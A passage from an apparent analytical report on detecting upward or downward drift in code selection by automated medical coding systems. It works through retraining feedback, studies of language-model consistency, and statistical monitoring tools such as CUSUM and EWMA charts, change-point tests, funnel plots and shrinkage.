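The following model is an illustration with invented rates. Suppose an operator regularly retrains the coder on its own ambiguous cases after staff have corrected some of them. Let u be the share of lower codes that staff change to the higher one, and d the share of higher codes that they change to the lower one. If the retrained coder reproduces the corrected mix, then

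next q = q + u(1 − q) − d·q.

Suppose someone questions one in five codes in each direction, and staff accept 60 percent of the proposed upward corrections, because the extra revenue is easy to see, but 20 percent of the downward ones. Then u is 12 percent (0.2 × 0.6) and d is 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). If q starts at 50 percent, the first round adds 6 points and removes 2, so q becomes 54 percent. The table also shows the results if staff accept 40 percent of corrections in both directions, or 20 percent of upward and 60 percent of downward corrections.

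| Retraining round | q if staff favor upward corrections | q if staff treat both equally | q if staff favor downward corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 50.0% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 57.4% | 50.0% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| 4 | 62.6% | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 50.0% | 35.5% |
| Long run | 75.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |

After five rounds of upward drift, a practice with 30,000 ambiguous visits a year bills about 4,360 more at level 4, which adds about $176,000 at 2026 Medicare rates. No one intended to raise the level, and every correction may have been defensible.

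Plotted over time, q rises in steps that get smaller, or smoothly if retraining is frequent. The rise slows because fewer lower codes remain to correct, and q settles at u ÷ (u + d). That limit depends only on the ratio of u to d, so if staff questioned one code in twenty instead of one in five, q would still settle at 75 percent but take longer to get there.

Including older data in training can limit how far q rises. If half of every training set consisted of the original human-coded notes, in which 50 percent of ambiguous cases received the higher code, q would level off at about 53 percent.

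Real retraining would not copy the corrected mix so exactly, and staff might become more cautious as level 4 visits increased. The model also depends on acceptance rates by direction, which no operator or vendor appears to have published. The model shows that one-sided feedback could cause drift, but there is no evidence yet on how often it does.

### Changes in the codes and the notes

Some changes in code selection have causes outside the automated coder. New ICD-10-CM codes take effect each October and new CPT codes each January, and a revised guideline can change which of two codes is defensible. Code selection should then shift abruptly on the effective date, only in the affected code families, and the same shift should appear at practices with human coders. If the developer updates the software late, the automated coder will shift later than the human coders.

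Liu and Nguyen (2026) note in *Bridging the Version Gap* that developers usually train coding models for one version of the ICD. When Liu and Nguyen added notes coded under the older ICD-9 to an ICD-10 model's training data, its F1 score on about 18,000 rare codes was 27 percent higher than with ICD-10 data alone. Mixing versions may therefore help an automated coder with new codes, which have few examples at first, but the study did not follow a coder through a yearly update.

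Ambient scribes change the notes that the coder reads but not the coder itself. Each doctor's codes may shift abruptly when that doctor adopts a scribe, and across a large practice these shifts add up to a gradual trend as adoption spreads. The codes of doctors without a scribe should not change, and neither should the coder's output when it is rerun on notes stored before the scribes arrived.

A more detailed record of the same care can also lead an automated coder to add a wrong code. *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* tested GPT-4o on German procedure codes for brain tumor surgery. The most common mistake was to add a code for cranioplasty, a repair of the skull, when the record did not support it. A detailed description of the surgeon putting back the piece of bone removed for access seemed to trigger this mistake.

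### How stable coding models are

Developers usually try to stop a language model's answers from varying between runs by setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that results on clinical notes still varied at that setting and attributes the variation to the hosting infrastructure. Nassar and colleagues also used a temperature of zero, and over five repetitions ProFees's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.58 points, compared with 2.19 for the bare prompt.

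A model is especially likely to give inconsistent answers when the text is ambiguous. In *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records*, GPT-4 read each medical report ten times and gave the same answers every time for 73.6 percent of the reports. For one patient, it recorded chronic lung disease as present five times and absent five times. Newer models vary too. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two identically configured runs of GPT-5.4 on 1,131 records for a literature review. The runs disagreed on 94 records, although they kept similar numbers overall (493 and 509).

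Variation between runs of the same model adds scatter without a trend, so replacing the model is a greater risk. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) measured agreement when language models sorted text into categories, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Repeated runs of one model scored between 0.76 and 0.92, while different models scored between 0.66 and 0.72 with each other. The texts were not medical records, but an automated clinical coder faces the same problem when its model is replaced.

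An automated coder's accuracy can fall sharply when it moves to a new hospital. Ponthongmak and colleagues (2023), in *Development and external validation of automated ICD-10 coding from discharge summaries*, trained a model on 15,329 summaries from a hospital in Bangkok. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds, the model scored 0.66 on the Bangkok hospital's records and 0.37 on American records, then 0.69 after further training on American data. The two settings differ in patients, notes and coding rules, so we cannot attribute the drop to local coding habits alone.

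There is less evidence on the effect of time. Shing and colleagues cite *Extreme multi-label ICD classification* (Blanco, Pérez and Casillas, 2020) as evidence that accuracy drops across admission years. *Time Matters* (2024) tested biomedical language models on text from different periods and found smaller losses in performance between neighboring periods, although distance in time did not determine the size of the loss. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* found only a mild decline in a classifier built on emergency department notes from 2012 to 2017, which detected 79 percent of cases in the original test and 76 percent in 2018 to 2021.

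Like the accuracy figures for ProFees, these results do not show which way a coder's choices moved.

### Whether language models lean toward higher codes

The closest direct test of whether models tend to err in one direction used symptom ratings instead of billing codes. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* compared three models' ratings of patients' symptom severity with clinicians' ratings. When a model and the clinicians fell on opposite sides of a cutoff, the model's rating was usually higher. This was true of 57 percent of the errors by GPT-4o, 63 percent by Gemini 2.5 and 70 percent by Claude 3.5.

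Those shares partly reflect the patients, because a model had more chances to err upward than downward if clinicians rated most symptoms below the cutoff. The total symptom score avoids this problem. It was significantly higher than the clinicians' for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT-4o, so the tendency to score higher than clinicians seems to vary by model. The reviewer who classified the disagreements judged 29 to 39 percent of them ambiguous, depending on the model.

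Studies of diagnosis coding also differ on whether models overcode or undercode. The models that Yuan and colleagues tested tended to overcode. CODEXA seems to undercode complex hospital stays, where 65 percent of the codes it assigned were correct but it found only 56 percent of the codes it should have. Llama 3.3 assigned too many symptom codes and gpt-oss slightly too few. Changing the model could therefore increase or decrease the number of codes assigned.

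No published study appears to have told a language model what each code pays and then checked whether its choices changed. There is no published record of q over time for any deployed product. Cohen warns that an algorithm could lean toward higher levels across a whole specialty, but gives no measured case. *Artificial intelligence-assisted medical coding and DRG management*, a review of the field, describes the evidence on language models as mainly early experiments and narrow validation studies. Vendors and large health systems hold the claims and version histories that could settle the question.

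### The Drift Sentinel design

A monitor that detects a change still has to identify the cause. Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, proposed a design for this in April, called the Drift Sentinel. For each code, it stores a "fingerprint" of how providers use the code: which other codes appear with it, the demographics of the patients, its pattern over time, and how its use varies between institutions. At regular intervals it compares the current fingerprint with a baseline, and it raises an alert if the difference passes a threshold. It then assigns one of three probable causes:

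- **Epidemiological:** the patients or their diseases changed. Clinically related codes should move together.
- **Administrative:** coding practice, billing policy or documentation workflow changed. Codes in the same billing category should move together.
- **Terminological:** the code set or the meaning of a code changed. The shift should coincide with a known release date.

Nobody has tested the design in a working system. Stummer states that the paper contains no empirical validation, and the accompanying program of about 250 lines runs on synthetic data. The closest existing work, Xiong and colleagues' *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), used real hospital records and simulations of gradual drift and sudden coding transitions. It was designed to keep a suicide-risk model accurate as the data changed, and it does not sort changes by cause.

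The three categories are too coarse for selection drift, because a new model version, a lower confidence threshold and a longer note from a scribe would all count as administrative. The sorting rules could also misclassify changes. If a new model lists more of each patient's accompanying illnesses, clinically related codes will rise together, as they would if patients had become sicker. A new version released on October 1 could be mistaken for a code update.

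Setting the alert threshold would also be difficult. The sample program measures change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which, in bits, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the earlier example, a rise in the share of level 4 visits from 45 to 51 percent added $242,520 a year but produced a divergence of only 0.0026.

Stummer pairs the monitor with a "circuit breaker" for retraining. The system tags every code that AI influenced and pauses automatic retraining if such codes exceed a set share of the training data. Stummer suggests starting at 15 percent. In the feedback model above, AI influenced all of the training data, so the breaker would have stopped the first round. But if an autonomous coder handles most of a hospital's claims, its codes would exceed 15 percent almost immediately, whether or not its choices were drifting. The tags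 would be more useful if they also recorded the direction of each correction, which would give an operator the values of u and d.

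## Measuring code selection and detecting a change over time

Operators would most like to track q, the share of ambiguous cases in which the coder chooses the higher code. They can't calculate q from claims data, because a claim lists only the code the coder chose, not the others the record would have supported. Operators and insurers instead measure quantities that q affects, such as the share of visits coded at level 4, and then try to rule out other reasons for a change.

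Claims also don't show how a visit level was chosen. Nassar and colleagues note that production data include only the final code, without the ratings of problems, data and risk that led to it. An automated coder generates these ratings, so an operator who stores them can see which of the three is rising, though an insurer usually cannot.

### What to count

| Indicator | Formula | What it misses |
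|---|---|---|
| High visit levels | Visits at levels 4 and 5 ÷ all visits with a level | Moves from level 4 to 5, or from 2 to 3 |
| Complex stays | Stays with a CC or MCC ÷ stays in groups that have more than one severity tier | Moves from CC to MCC, and changes of main diagnosis |
| Case-mix index | Sum of relative weights ÷ stays | Whether coding or the patients changed |
| Diagnoses per encounter | Diagnosis codes ÷ encounters | Swaps of one code for another |
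| Mean risk score | Sum of members' scores ÷ members | Codes that do not count toward the score |
| Single-code rate | Encounters with the code ÷ encounters where it could apply | Every other code |
| Distance between distributions | Half the sum of the absolute changes in each code's share | The direction of the change |

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) give the formula for complex stays in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, an analysis of hospital claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They leave out single-tier groups, where an added complication cannot raise the tier.

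A share that groups several codes does not show shifts among them, even when those shifts raise payments. For example, if a practice moves 5 percent of its visits from level 4 to level 5, the combined share at levels 4 and 5 stays the same, but the payment for each of those visits rises by $56.78 at 2026 Medicare rates. The average fee per visit, calculated at fixed prices, would show the increase.

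The case-mix index has the opposite problem, because it responds to much more than coding. In a hospital with 10,000 stays, moving 365 of them to a tier with a relative weight 0.5 higher raises the index by about 0.018. Replacing 20 stays of weight 1 with 20 major operations of weight 10 raises it by about the same amount. CMS revises the weights every October, so an analyst should calculate the index for both years with the same set of weights.

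The number of diagnoses per encounter can rise without affecting payment, since many codes carry no payment weight. Payment can also rise while the number of diagnoses stays flat. For example, if a coder begins to record a patient's depression as moderate instead of mild, the patient has as many codes as before but a higher risk score. The mean risk score would show that change, but it also depends on the version of the scoring model, who joins or leaves the plan, and members' ages. Comparing the same members under one model version removes the effects of model updates and membership changes, but not the effect of aging.

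The rate of a single code is the most sensitive measure of a narrow change if the analyst chooses the right denominator. Wennberg and colleagues track the code for anemia after acute blood loss (D62) among maternity stays only. If maternity makes up a tenth of a hospital's stays, a rise of 10 percentage points among those stays adds only 1 point to the hospital-wide rate. However, someone has to decide beforehand which code to watch.

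A distance between whole distributions avoids that choice. If level 4 rises from 45 to 51 percent of visits and level 3 falls by the same 6 points, the distance is 6 points. The reverse shift gives the same distance, so the analyst still has to check the direction. The distance is also almost never zero. If a practice's visits are normally 5 percent level 2, 45 percent level 3, 45 percent level 4 and 5 percent level 5, chance alone produces an average distance of about 1.3 points in a month with 2,000 visits. An operator should therefore compare the current distance with its usual size in baseline months. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes a study that took a similar approach with audio recordings from COVID-19 research, tracking a measure of distance over time with a CUSUM, one of the charts explained below.

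### Separating case mix from change within services

A hospital's share of complex stays can rise even if no service changes its coding, because a service with many complex stays may grow faster than the others.

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a change into two parts. Demographers use it to compare death rates between populations with different age structures. Applied to hospital stays, it gives

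within-service part = sum over services of (average share of stays × change in complex share)

mix part = sum over services of (average complex share × change in share of stays)

Each average is the midpoint between the values for the earlier and later periods, so the two parts add up exactly to the total change. In the example below, medicine grows moderately and both services report more complex stays.

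| Service | Share of stays | Complex share | Within-service part (points) | Mix part (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 60% → 65% | 50% → 54% | 0.625 × 4 = 2.500 | 0.52 × 5 = 2.600 |
| Surgery | 40% → 35% | 30% → 33% | 0.375 × 3 = 1.125 | 0.315 × (−5) = −1.575 |
| Hospital | 100% | 42% → 46.65% | 3.625 | 1.025 |

Of the total rise of 4.65 points, 3.625 points lie within the services and 1.025 come from the change in mix.

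The 3.625 points could reflect sicker patients or fuller notes rather than selection drift, since these also count as changes within a service. So does a change in the mix of cases within medicine, such as more heart failure and fewer simple infections, which a split into two services cannot show.

Finer groups would help only if the automated coder has no influence on them. Suppose the analyst groups stays by coded diagnosis, and the coder begins to code ambiguous cases as sepsis instead of pneumonia. Those stays move from one group to the other, and Kitagawa's method counts this as a change in mix. Grouping by age or admitting department avoids this problem.

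A related method puts a price on the change. The analyst costs the current claims twice, once with their actual split between severity tiers and once with the split from the baseline period, using current prices both times. The difference is the cost of the shift between tiers, without the effect of price increases. Wennberg and colleagues used this method to estimate the cost of rising complexity, although by "case mix" they mean the split between tiers and not the mix of services. For each service,

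extra cost = current stays × change in complex share × price difference between tiers

Suppose the hospital in the table has 10,000 stays in the later period, and the higher tier pays $3,376 more, as in the earlier illustration. Medicine has 6,500 stays, and its share of complex stays rises by 4 percentage points, which adds 260 complex stays. Surgery has 3,500 stays and a rise of 3 points, which adds 105. The 365 extra complex stays cost $1,232,240. An analyst who applied the baseline split to the whole hospital would count 465 extra stays, at a cost of $1,569,840. The additional $337,600 comes from the growth of the medical service.

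### Control charts

An operator with a monthly figure still has to distinguish a real change from chance. If a practice has 2,000 visits a month and normally bills 45 percent of them at level 4, the monthly share will vary around 45 percent with a standard deviation of

σ = √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 2,000) = 1.11 percentage points.

Factories have long used control charts for this kind of problem. Shewhart (1926), Page (1954) and Roberts (1959) introduced the main types, according to *Bayesian EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts Under Different Loss Functions* (2020). Mohammed (2008) explains in *Plotting basic control charts* that users work in two phases. They first use historical data to set the baseline and check that it was stable, then compare new data with it.

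The Shewhart p-chart, for proportions, has a center line at the baseline and limits three standard deviations above and below it. For this practice the limits are 41.66 and 48.34 percent, and a month outside them is a signal. The chart tests each month separately, so it can miss a small change that persists, and users often add rules about runs of points. In *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) also count a signal when two of three consecutive points fall outside two standard deviations, or when eight in a row fall on the same side of the baseline.

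Page's cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they amount to strong evidence. Each month, the analyst subtracts the baseline from the current share and divides by σ to get z. Then

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + z − k)

The allowance k is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. The chart signals when the sum exceeds a limit, h. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. Without the floor at zero, a run of low months would build up what Woodall, in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, calls "credit," and a later rise would have to use that up before the chart could signal.

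A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects falls. Woodall observes that CUSUM users in health care typically omit this sum because they are looking for worse outcomes. A coding monitor needs both sums because drift can go in either direction.

Roberts's chart, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), smooths the series instead:

new average = λ × this month's share + (1 − λ) × old average

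With λ at 0.2, the current month has a weight of 20 percent, the previous month 16 percent, and earlier months progressively less. Because the average varies less than the monthly figures, its limits can be narrower. In this example, they settle about 1.09 points from the baseline at a common setting.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares how long the three charts take on average to signal after a sudden, lasting shift. Each chart has upper and lower limits, and the CUSUM and EWMA use the settings described above. With monthly data, the figures are in months.

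| Size of shift | Shewhart chart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and EWMA charts detect small shifts much faster than the Shewhart chart and produce fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster at detecting large shifts, such as the jump that might follow a new model release. Running it alongside a CUSUM covers both.

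The textbook describes starting the sum at half the limit instead of zero, which is useful in the weeks after such a release. The CUSUM then detects a 1σ shift in 6.4 periods on average instead of 10.4, and the average time to a false alarm drops only from 465 periods to 430.

### A rise of 0.2 points a month

Gradual drift is harder to detect than a sudden shift. Suppose the practice's share of level 4 visits rises by 0.2 points every month, to 45.2 percent in month 1 and 45.4 percent in month 2. Without random variation, the CUSUM would develop as follows.

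| Month | Visits at level 4 | z | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.4% | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 45.6% | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 46.0% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 46.4% | 1.26 | 1.99 |
| 9 | 46.8% | 1.62 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 47.0% | 1.80 | 5.35 |

The EWMA signals in month 9, and the CUSUM passes its limit of 5 in month 10. The Shewhart chart does not signal until month 17, when the share reaches 48.4 percent. By month 10 the practice has billed 220 extra visits at level 4, worth $8,892 at 2026 Medicare rates. By month 17 the total has risen to 612 visits, worth $24,737.

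Random variation between months would change these dates for both the Shewhart chart and the CUSUM. A high month can push a point over the Shewhart limit early, and with a σ of 1.11 points, the Shewhart chart has a 54 percent chance of signaling by month 12.

The number of visits matters as much as the type of chart. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger practices with the same monthly rise.

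| Visits a month | σ (points) | Shewhart signal | CUSUM signal | EWMA signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.52 | Month 53 | Month 22 | Month 22 |
| 2,000 | 1.11 | Month 17 | Month 10 | Month 9 |
| 20,000 | 0.35 | Month 6 | Month 5 | Month 4 |

Code selection at a small clinic could drift for almost two years before any of the charts signaled. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reports on models that grade clinical AI should state which changes the monitoring can detect and how quickly. An operator of an automated coder could publish a table like this one for its own sites.

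Neuburger and colleagues compared the charts on yes-or-no data, the form most coding indicators take. They set each chart to give about one false alarm per 10,000 patients. When an event's frequency doubled from 1 to 2 percent of patients, the CUSUM signaled after 750 patients on average, the EWMA after 990 and the p-chart after 1,000. The CUSUM's relative advantage was larger for common events. When the frequency rose from 50 to 65 percent, the CUSUM signaled after 110 patients, the p-chart after 200 and the EWMA after 250.

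They also found that a p-chart may be unable to detect a fall in the rate of a rare event, because its lower limit is zero. For example, if an automated coder stopped assigning a code that belongs on 1 percent of claims, a p-chart with too few claims per period would never signal. A CUSUM for decreases detected a halving of such a rate after 1,500 patients.

### Adjusting the chart for the patients

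All of these charts compare the practice with one fixed baseline, so sicker patients can set them off. A risk-adjusted CUSUM gives each visit its own expected probability, p, of being a level 4. The analyst estimates p from baseline data, using facts such as the patient's age and the reason for the visit. Each visit then adds a score to the sum:

score if level 4 = ln R − ln(1 + p(R − 1))

score if not level 4 = −ln(1 + p(R − 1))

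R is the odds ratio that the chart should detect, so an R of 2 means the odds of level 4 have doubled. At that setting, a level 4 code adds 0.43 to the sum if its expected probability was 30 percent, but only 0.16 if it was 70 percent. An influx of patients who clearly merit level 4 has little effect on the sum because the model already assigns them a high probability of that code.

Neuburger and colleagues used an R of 2, which suits many clinical outcomes but is too high for most coding drift. It corresponds to a doubling of the odds, which would take a practice from 45 percent level 4 to 62 percent. If the share rose only to 51 percent, as in the earlier example where q went from 50 to 70, the average score would still be slightly negative (−0.018 per visit) and the sum would keep falling back toward zero. The share would have to pass 53.6 percent before the sum tended to rise. Neuburger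 and colleagues advise setting R to the smallest change that the monitor needs to detect, which for a rise from 45 to 51 percent is about 1.27.

The adjustment depends on an accurate prediction of p. Woodall recommends monitoring the risk model itself over time and describes an early risk-adjusted chart for Down syndrome that used the mother's age as its predictor. Coding practice cannot change this predictor, as it can a list of diagnoses. If the analyst predicts visit levels from the patient's coded illnesses and the automated coder starts to list more illnesses, the expected level rises along with the billed level, and the chart does not signal the change.

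### Finding the date of a change

A change-point test works on a completed series, such as the past two years of monthly figures. The analyst tries every possible date as a dividing line and calculates

T = difference between the averages before and after ÷ (σ × √(1/months before + 1/months after))

The date with the largest T is the most likely time of the change. The analyst must hold that value to a stricter threshold than a single comparison, because the largest of 23 results will often be high by chance. Woodall considers change-point methods much better than CUSUM charts for examining historical data, but prefers CUSUM charts for detecting lasting shifts as new data arrive.

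If the share was 45 percent for twelve months and 48 percent for the next twelve, T is 6.6 when the data are split at the true date of the change and 3.8 when they are split six months earlier. An operator could then check whether the date with the largest T matches a model release or a prompt edit.

The test can mislead if the change was gradual. If a share rises by 0.2 points a month for two years, the averages before and after any dividing date differ by 2.4 points. T is therefore largest in the middle, after month 12, even though the share rose no faster then than at any other time. An analyst should also fit a straight line to the data before looking for a cause on that date.

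The CUSUM also gives a rough date for when the drift began. In the example, the sum last rose from zero in month 3, two months after the true start.

### False alarms, seasons and late claims

A Shewhart chart with monthly data should produce a false alarm about every 370 months, or 31 years, but an operator who runs hundreds of charts would still see one in most months. The settings that Neuburger and colleagues used would produce a false alarm every 10,000 patients, or every five months at this practice. They note that a higher rate of false alarms is more acceptable for internal monitoring than for public reporting of outcomes such as deaths.

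In practice, false alarms are more common than the theory predicts. The formula for σ assumes visits are independent, but one doctor's visits tend to resemble each other, and a week's absence can change the monthly figure. Woodall calls the extra variation overdispersion and says statisticians have not settled on the best way to adjust for it. If the practice's true monthly standard deviation were 2 points instead of 1.11, a chart with limits based on 1.11 would give a false alarm about every ten or eleven months. Calculating σ from the actual variation between baseline months corrects this but slows detection. With a σ of 2 points, the CUSUM would signal the gradual rise in month 15 instead of month 10.

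Seasonal patterns can also set off an alarm on a chart. Data from Wennberg and colleagues show one at the nine in ten hospitals where complexity grew more slowly. Their complex share rose by 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points between the third and fourth quarters of 2022, 2023 and 2024. It fell by 1.4 and 1.6 points between the first and second quarters of 2023 and 2024. Winter illness probably explains most of this. The yearly code update also takes effect in October, but its effect would not reverse every spring. Comparing only the third quarters shows a much smaller and steadier rise, from 51.5 to 52.1 to 52.6 percent.

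An analyst can allow for seasons by calculating a separate expected value for each calendar month from two or more baseline years. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier is simpler but less sensitive to drift. If the drift is 0.2 points a month, the year-on-year gap reaches 2.4 points after a year and stays there, below the three-sigma limit.

Late claims distort the most recent months, especially if complex cases take longer to bill. Suppose that a month after the visits, 90 percent of the level 3 claims have arrived but only 80 percent of the level 4 claims. If the true share of level 4 is 45 percent, it will be only 42.1 percent of the claims received so far. Compared with a baseline of complete data, this difference could look like a fall of almost 3 points when nothing has changed, or hide a real rise of the same size.

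One solution is to compare months at the same age, for example by counting only the claims that arrived within 60 days for both the baseline and current months. But an autonomous coder may speed up billing, so that more of the complex claims arrive in time and their share rises without any change in coding. An operator can avoid this problem by counting codes in the software's log on the day it assigns them, while an insurer has to wait until nearly all the claims are in.

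### Freezing the baseline

Many monitoring systems compare current data with a recent period that moves forward every month. This keeps the baseline up to date, but it can hide gradual drift. In the example, the average of the last three months is always about 0.4 points below the current month's figure. That is 0.36 standard deviations, less than the CUSUM's allowance of 0.5, so the sum never leaves zero. After two years the practice bills 49.8 percent of its visits at level 4, and neither the CUSUM nor the Shewhart chart has signaled.

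A longer rolling period helps somewhat. With a twelve-month average, the gap settles at 1.3 points, and the CUSUM signals in month 14 instead of month 10. The Shewhart chart still never signals.

A frozen baseline avoids this, but the baseline period should predate the software change or other event of interest, show no shift in a change-point test, and contain enough data. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, estimates of σ from a standard baseline study are too low about half the time, which makes the limits too narrow. In one of the textbook's examples, with 100 baseline observations, the EWMA limits had to be about 15 percent wider than usual to give 90 percent confidence of achieving the intended false alarm rate.

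A threshold that works at one site may fail at another. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring in clinical risk models, ran a CUSUM on 48 simulated data streams, in three sets of 16 that differed only in the random numbers used to generate them. At the middle of three thresholds, all 27 false alarms came from one set, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A health system that sets the threshold h on one hospital's data should therefore test it on data from each of its other hospitals before using it there.

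Even a frozen baseline eventually becomes outdated, most obviously when an official rule changes which codes are defensible. The operator then needs a new baseline, and each replacement can hide drift that has not yet caused a signal. A clinic with 200 visits a month that reset its baseline and its CUSUM every January would never detect the rise of 0.2 points a month, because the chart needs 22 months to signal. An operator who keeps the original baseline on file, along with the date, reason and size of each adjustment, can still calculate the total change since monitoring began.

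## Comparing providers, services and payers

Even a frozen baseline only compares a clinic with its own past. If the clinic already billed an unusually high share of visits at level 4 when monitoring began, that share becomes the baseline and the chart never flags it. If the share then rises by 6 points, the chart cannot show whether the rise is specific to that clinic or happened everywhere after a rule change. An analyst has to compare the clinic with others to find out.

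### Medicare's reports to providers

Medicare gives hospitals such a comparison in PEPPER, the Program for Evaluating Payment Patterns Electronic Report. PEPPER dates from 2002, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *CMS relaunches PEPPER for short-term acute care hospitals* (2026). CMS paused it in 2023, issued a limited version in August 2025 and had relaunched it for short-term acute care hospitals by January 2026. In July, CMS's *MLN Connects Newsletter* (2026) announced a relaunch for every type of Medicare facility. CMS released reports for long-term and rehabilitation hospitals that month and planned to release those for psychiatric facilities in August. Reports for skilled nursing facilities were due in September, according to *PEPPER relaunch wraps in September* (2026) from HCC Buddy, a website for coders.

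Comparative billing reports similarly show individual clinicians how their billing differs from that of their peers. Alliance Daily's *CMS Provides Update on PEPPER Release* (2025) noted that the pause also covered these reports. CMS's July notice says organizations can request access to the reports but gives no release dates.

PEPPER marks a hospital as high if it is above the 80th percentile of its peers on a measure. For coding measures, PEPPER also marks hospitals below the 20th percentile as possible undercoders, according to HCC Buddy. CMS hides any count under 11.

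A percentile limit marks about the same number of hospitals in every period, however carefully they all code. For example, one in five is always above the 80th percentile. Percentile ranks also don't account for hospital size. If 42 percent of stays are normally complex, random variation will be about 5 points at a hospital with 100 stays and 1 point at a hospital with 2,500, so chance will put small hospitals over the limits more often.

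### Funnel plots

A funnel plot corrects for size. The analyst plots each provider's rate against its number of cases and draws limits at

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the average rate for the whole group and n is the provider's number of cases. The limits are wide for small providers and narrow for large ones, which gives the plot its shape. With 45 percent of visits at level 4 across all practices, they are as follows.

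| Visits | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.1% | 59.9% |
| 400 | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| 2,000 | 41.7% | 48.3% |
| 10,000 | 43.5% | 46.5% |

A practice that bills 51 percent of its visits at level 4 is outside the limits only if it has more than about 620 visits.

Practices treat different patients, but the formula assumes they would all have the same rate if chance played no part. Overdispersion is therefore a bigger problem here than on a chart of one practice. Suppose the practices' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points because some treat sicker people. Among 200 practices with 2,000 visits each, about 59 would be outside the limits, and the plot would be useless for choosing which to investigate.

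The analyst can allow for this by adding the variance between practices to the variance from chance. The limits for a practice with 2,000 visits then widen from 3.3 to 9.6 points on each side. The wider limits remove nearly all the false alarms, but a practice whose share drifted from 45 to 51 percent would be well inside them.

Plotting each practice's change since the previous year is better for detecting drift. A practice with sicker patients usually had them the year before too, so most of the difference between practices cancels out. With 2,000 visits in each year, the limits on the change are about 4.7 points, so a rise of 6 points is outside them.

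### Shrinking the estimates for small groups

A multilevel model estimates all the providers' rates together and pulls each one toward the group average. The pull is strongest where there are few cases:

estimate = w × provider's own rate + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance between providers ÷ (variance between providers + variance from chance)

Suppose a doctor bills 60 percent of 50 visits at level 4, in a group that averages 45 percent and has the same 3-point spread as before. The weight w is 0.15, so the model's estimate is 47.3 percent. If a practice bills the same 60 percent over 2,000 visits, w is 0.88 and the estimate is 58.2 percent. Shrinkage prevents the smallest providers from filling both ends of a ranking, but it also hides real drift in a small clinic until enough visits accumulate.

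In *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, Chang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used shrinkage to rank 427 Medicare Advantage contracts by coding intensity. They studied 128,455 people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan in 2019. Half of the contracts had 49 or fewer of these switchers, so the raw rates would have been very unreliable.

The researchers grouped people by their risk score from the year before the switch, when no private plan had influenced their diagnoses. They shrank each contract's diagnosis rates toward the market average, then compared contracts only within the same local market. They combined the local comparisons into a national ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking competitors who have not all played each other. They repeated the process on 1,000 resampled versions of the data to get a range of plausible ranks for each contract.

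The resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.19 with a simple ranking by average risk score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A contract's place therefore depends heavily on how the analyst adjusts for patients and location. Nobody knows the true order, and Chang and colleagues present their ranking as a way to choose which contracts to audit first, not as evidence of misreporting.

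### Ten thousand charts

Comparing many groups at once multiplies the false alarms. An organization that tracks 20 codes monthly for each of 500 clinicians has 10,000 charts. With limits at three standard deviations, chance alone puts 0.27 percent of the monthly points outside them, which is about 27 false alarms a month. The alarms also tend to cluster, because a clinician who bills more visits at level 4 usually bills fewer at level 3.

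One remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of alarms that are false. For each chart, the analyst calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a deviation at least as large. The analyst sorts the 10,000 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p-value ≤ (position in the list ÷ 10,000) × 10%

and then investigates that chart and every chart before it. If the tests are independent, no more than about a tenth of the alarms should be false on average. A deviation of exactly three standard deviations has a p-value of 0.27 percent, so the analyst would act on it only if at least 270 charts had deviations that large. Chance would account for about 27 of those 270.

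### Codes that pay more and codes that do not

An analyst can also compare services within one provider. Some code families contain a payment step, meaning that one code pays more than its neighbor. For example, recording recurrent depression as moderate instead of mild raises a risk score, while specifying which knee hurts does not. If patients become sicker or notes become fuller, the more severe or specific codes should become more common in both kinds of family. If a coder has shifted toward higher-paying codes, the increase should be concentrated in families with a payment step.

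Suppose that at one hospital the more severe or specific codes gain 6 points in families with a payment step and 5 points in other families. At a second hospital, they gain 6 points in families with a payment step and none in the others. The first hospital's pattern is consistent with sicker patients, fuller notes, or a coder that has become more specific about everything. Sicker patients would not easily explain the second hospital's pattern, but a documentation change could, if the hospital has trained its doctors to describe the paying conditions more fully.

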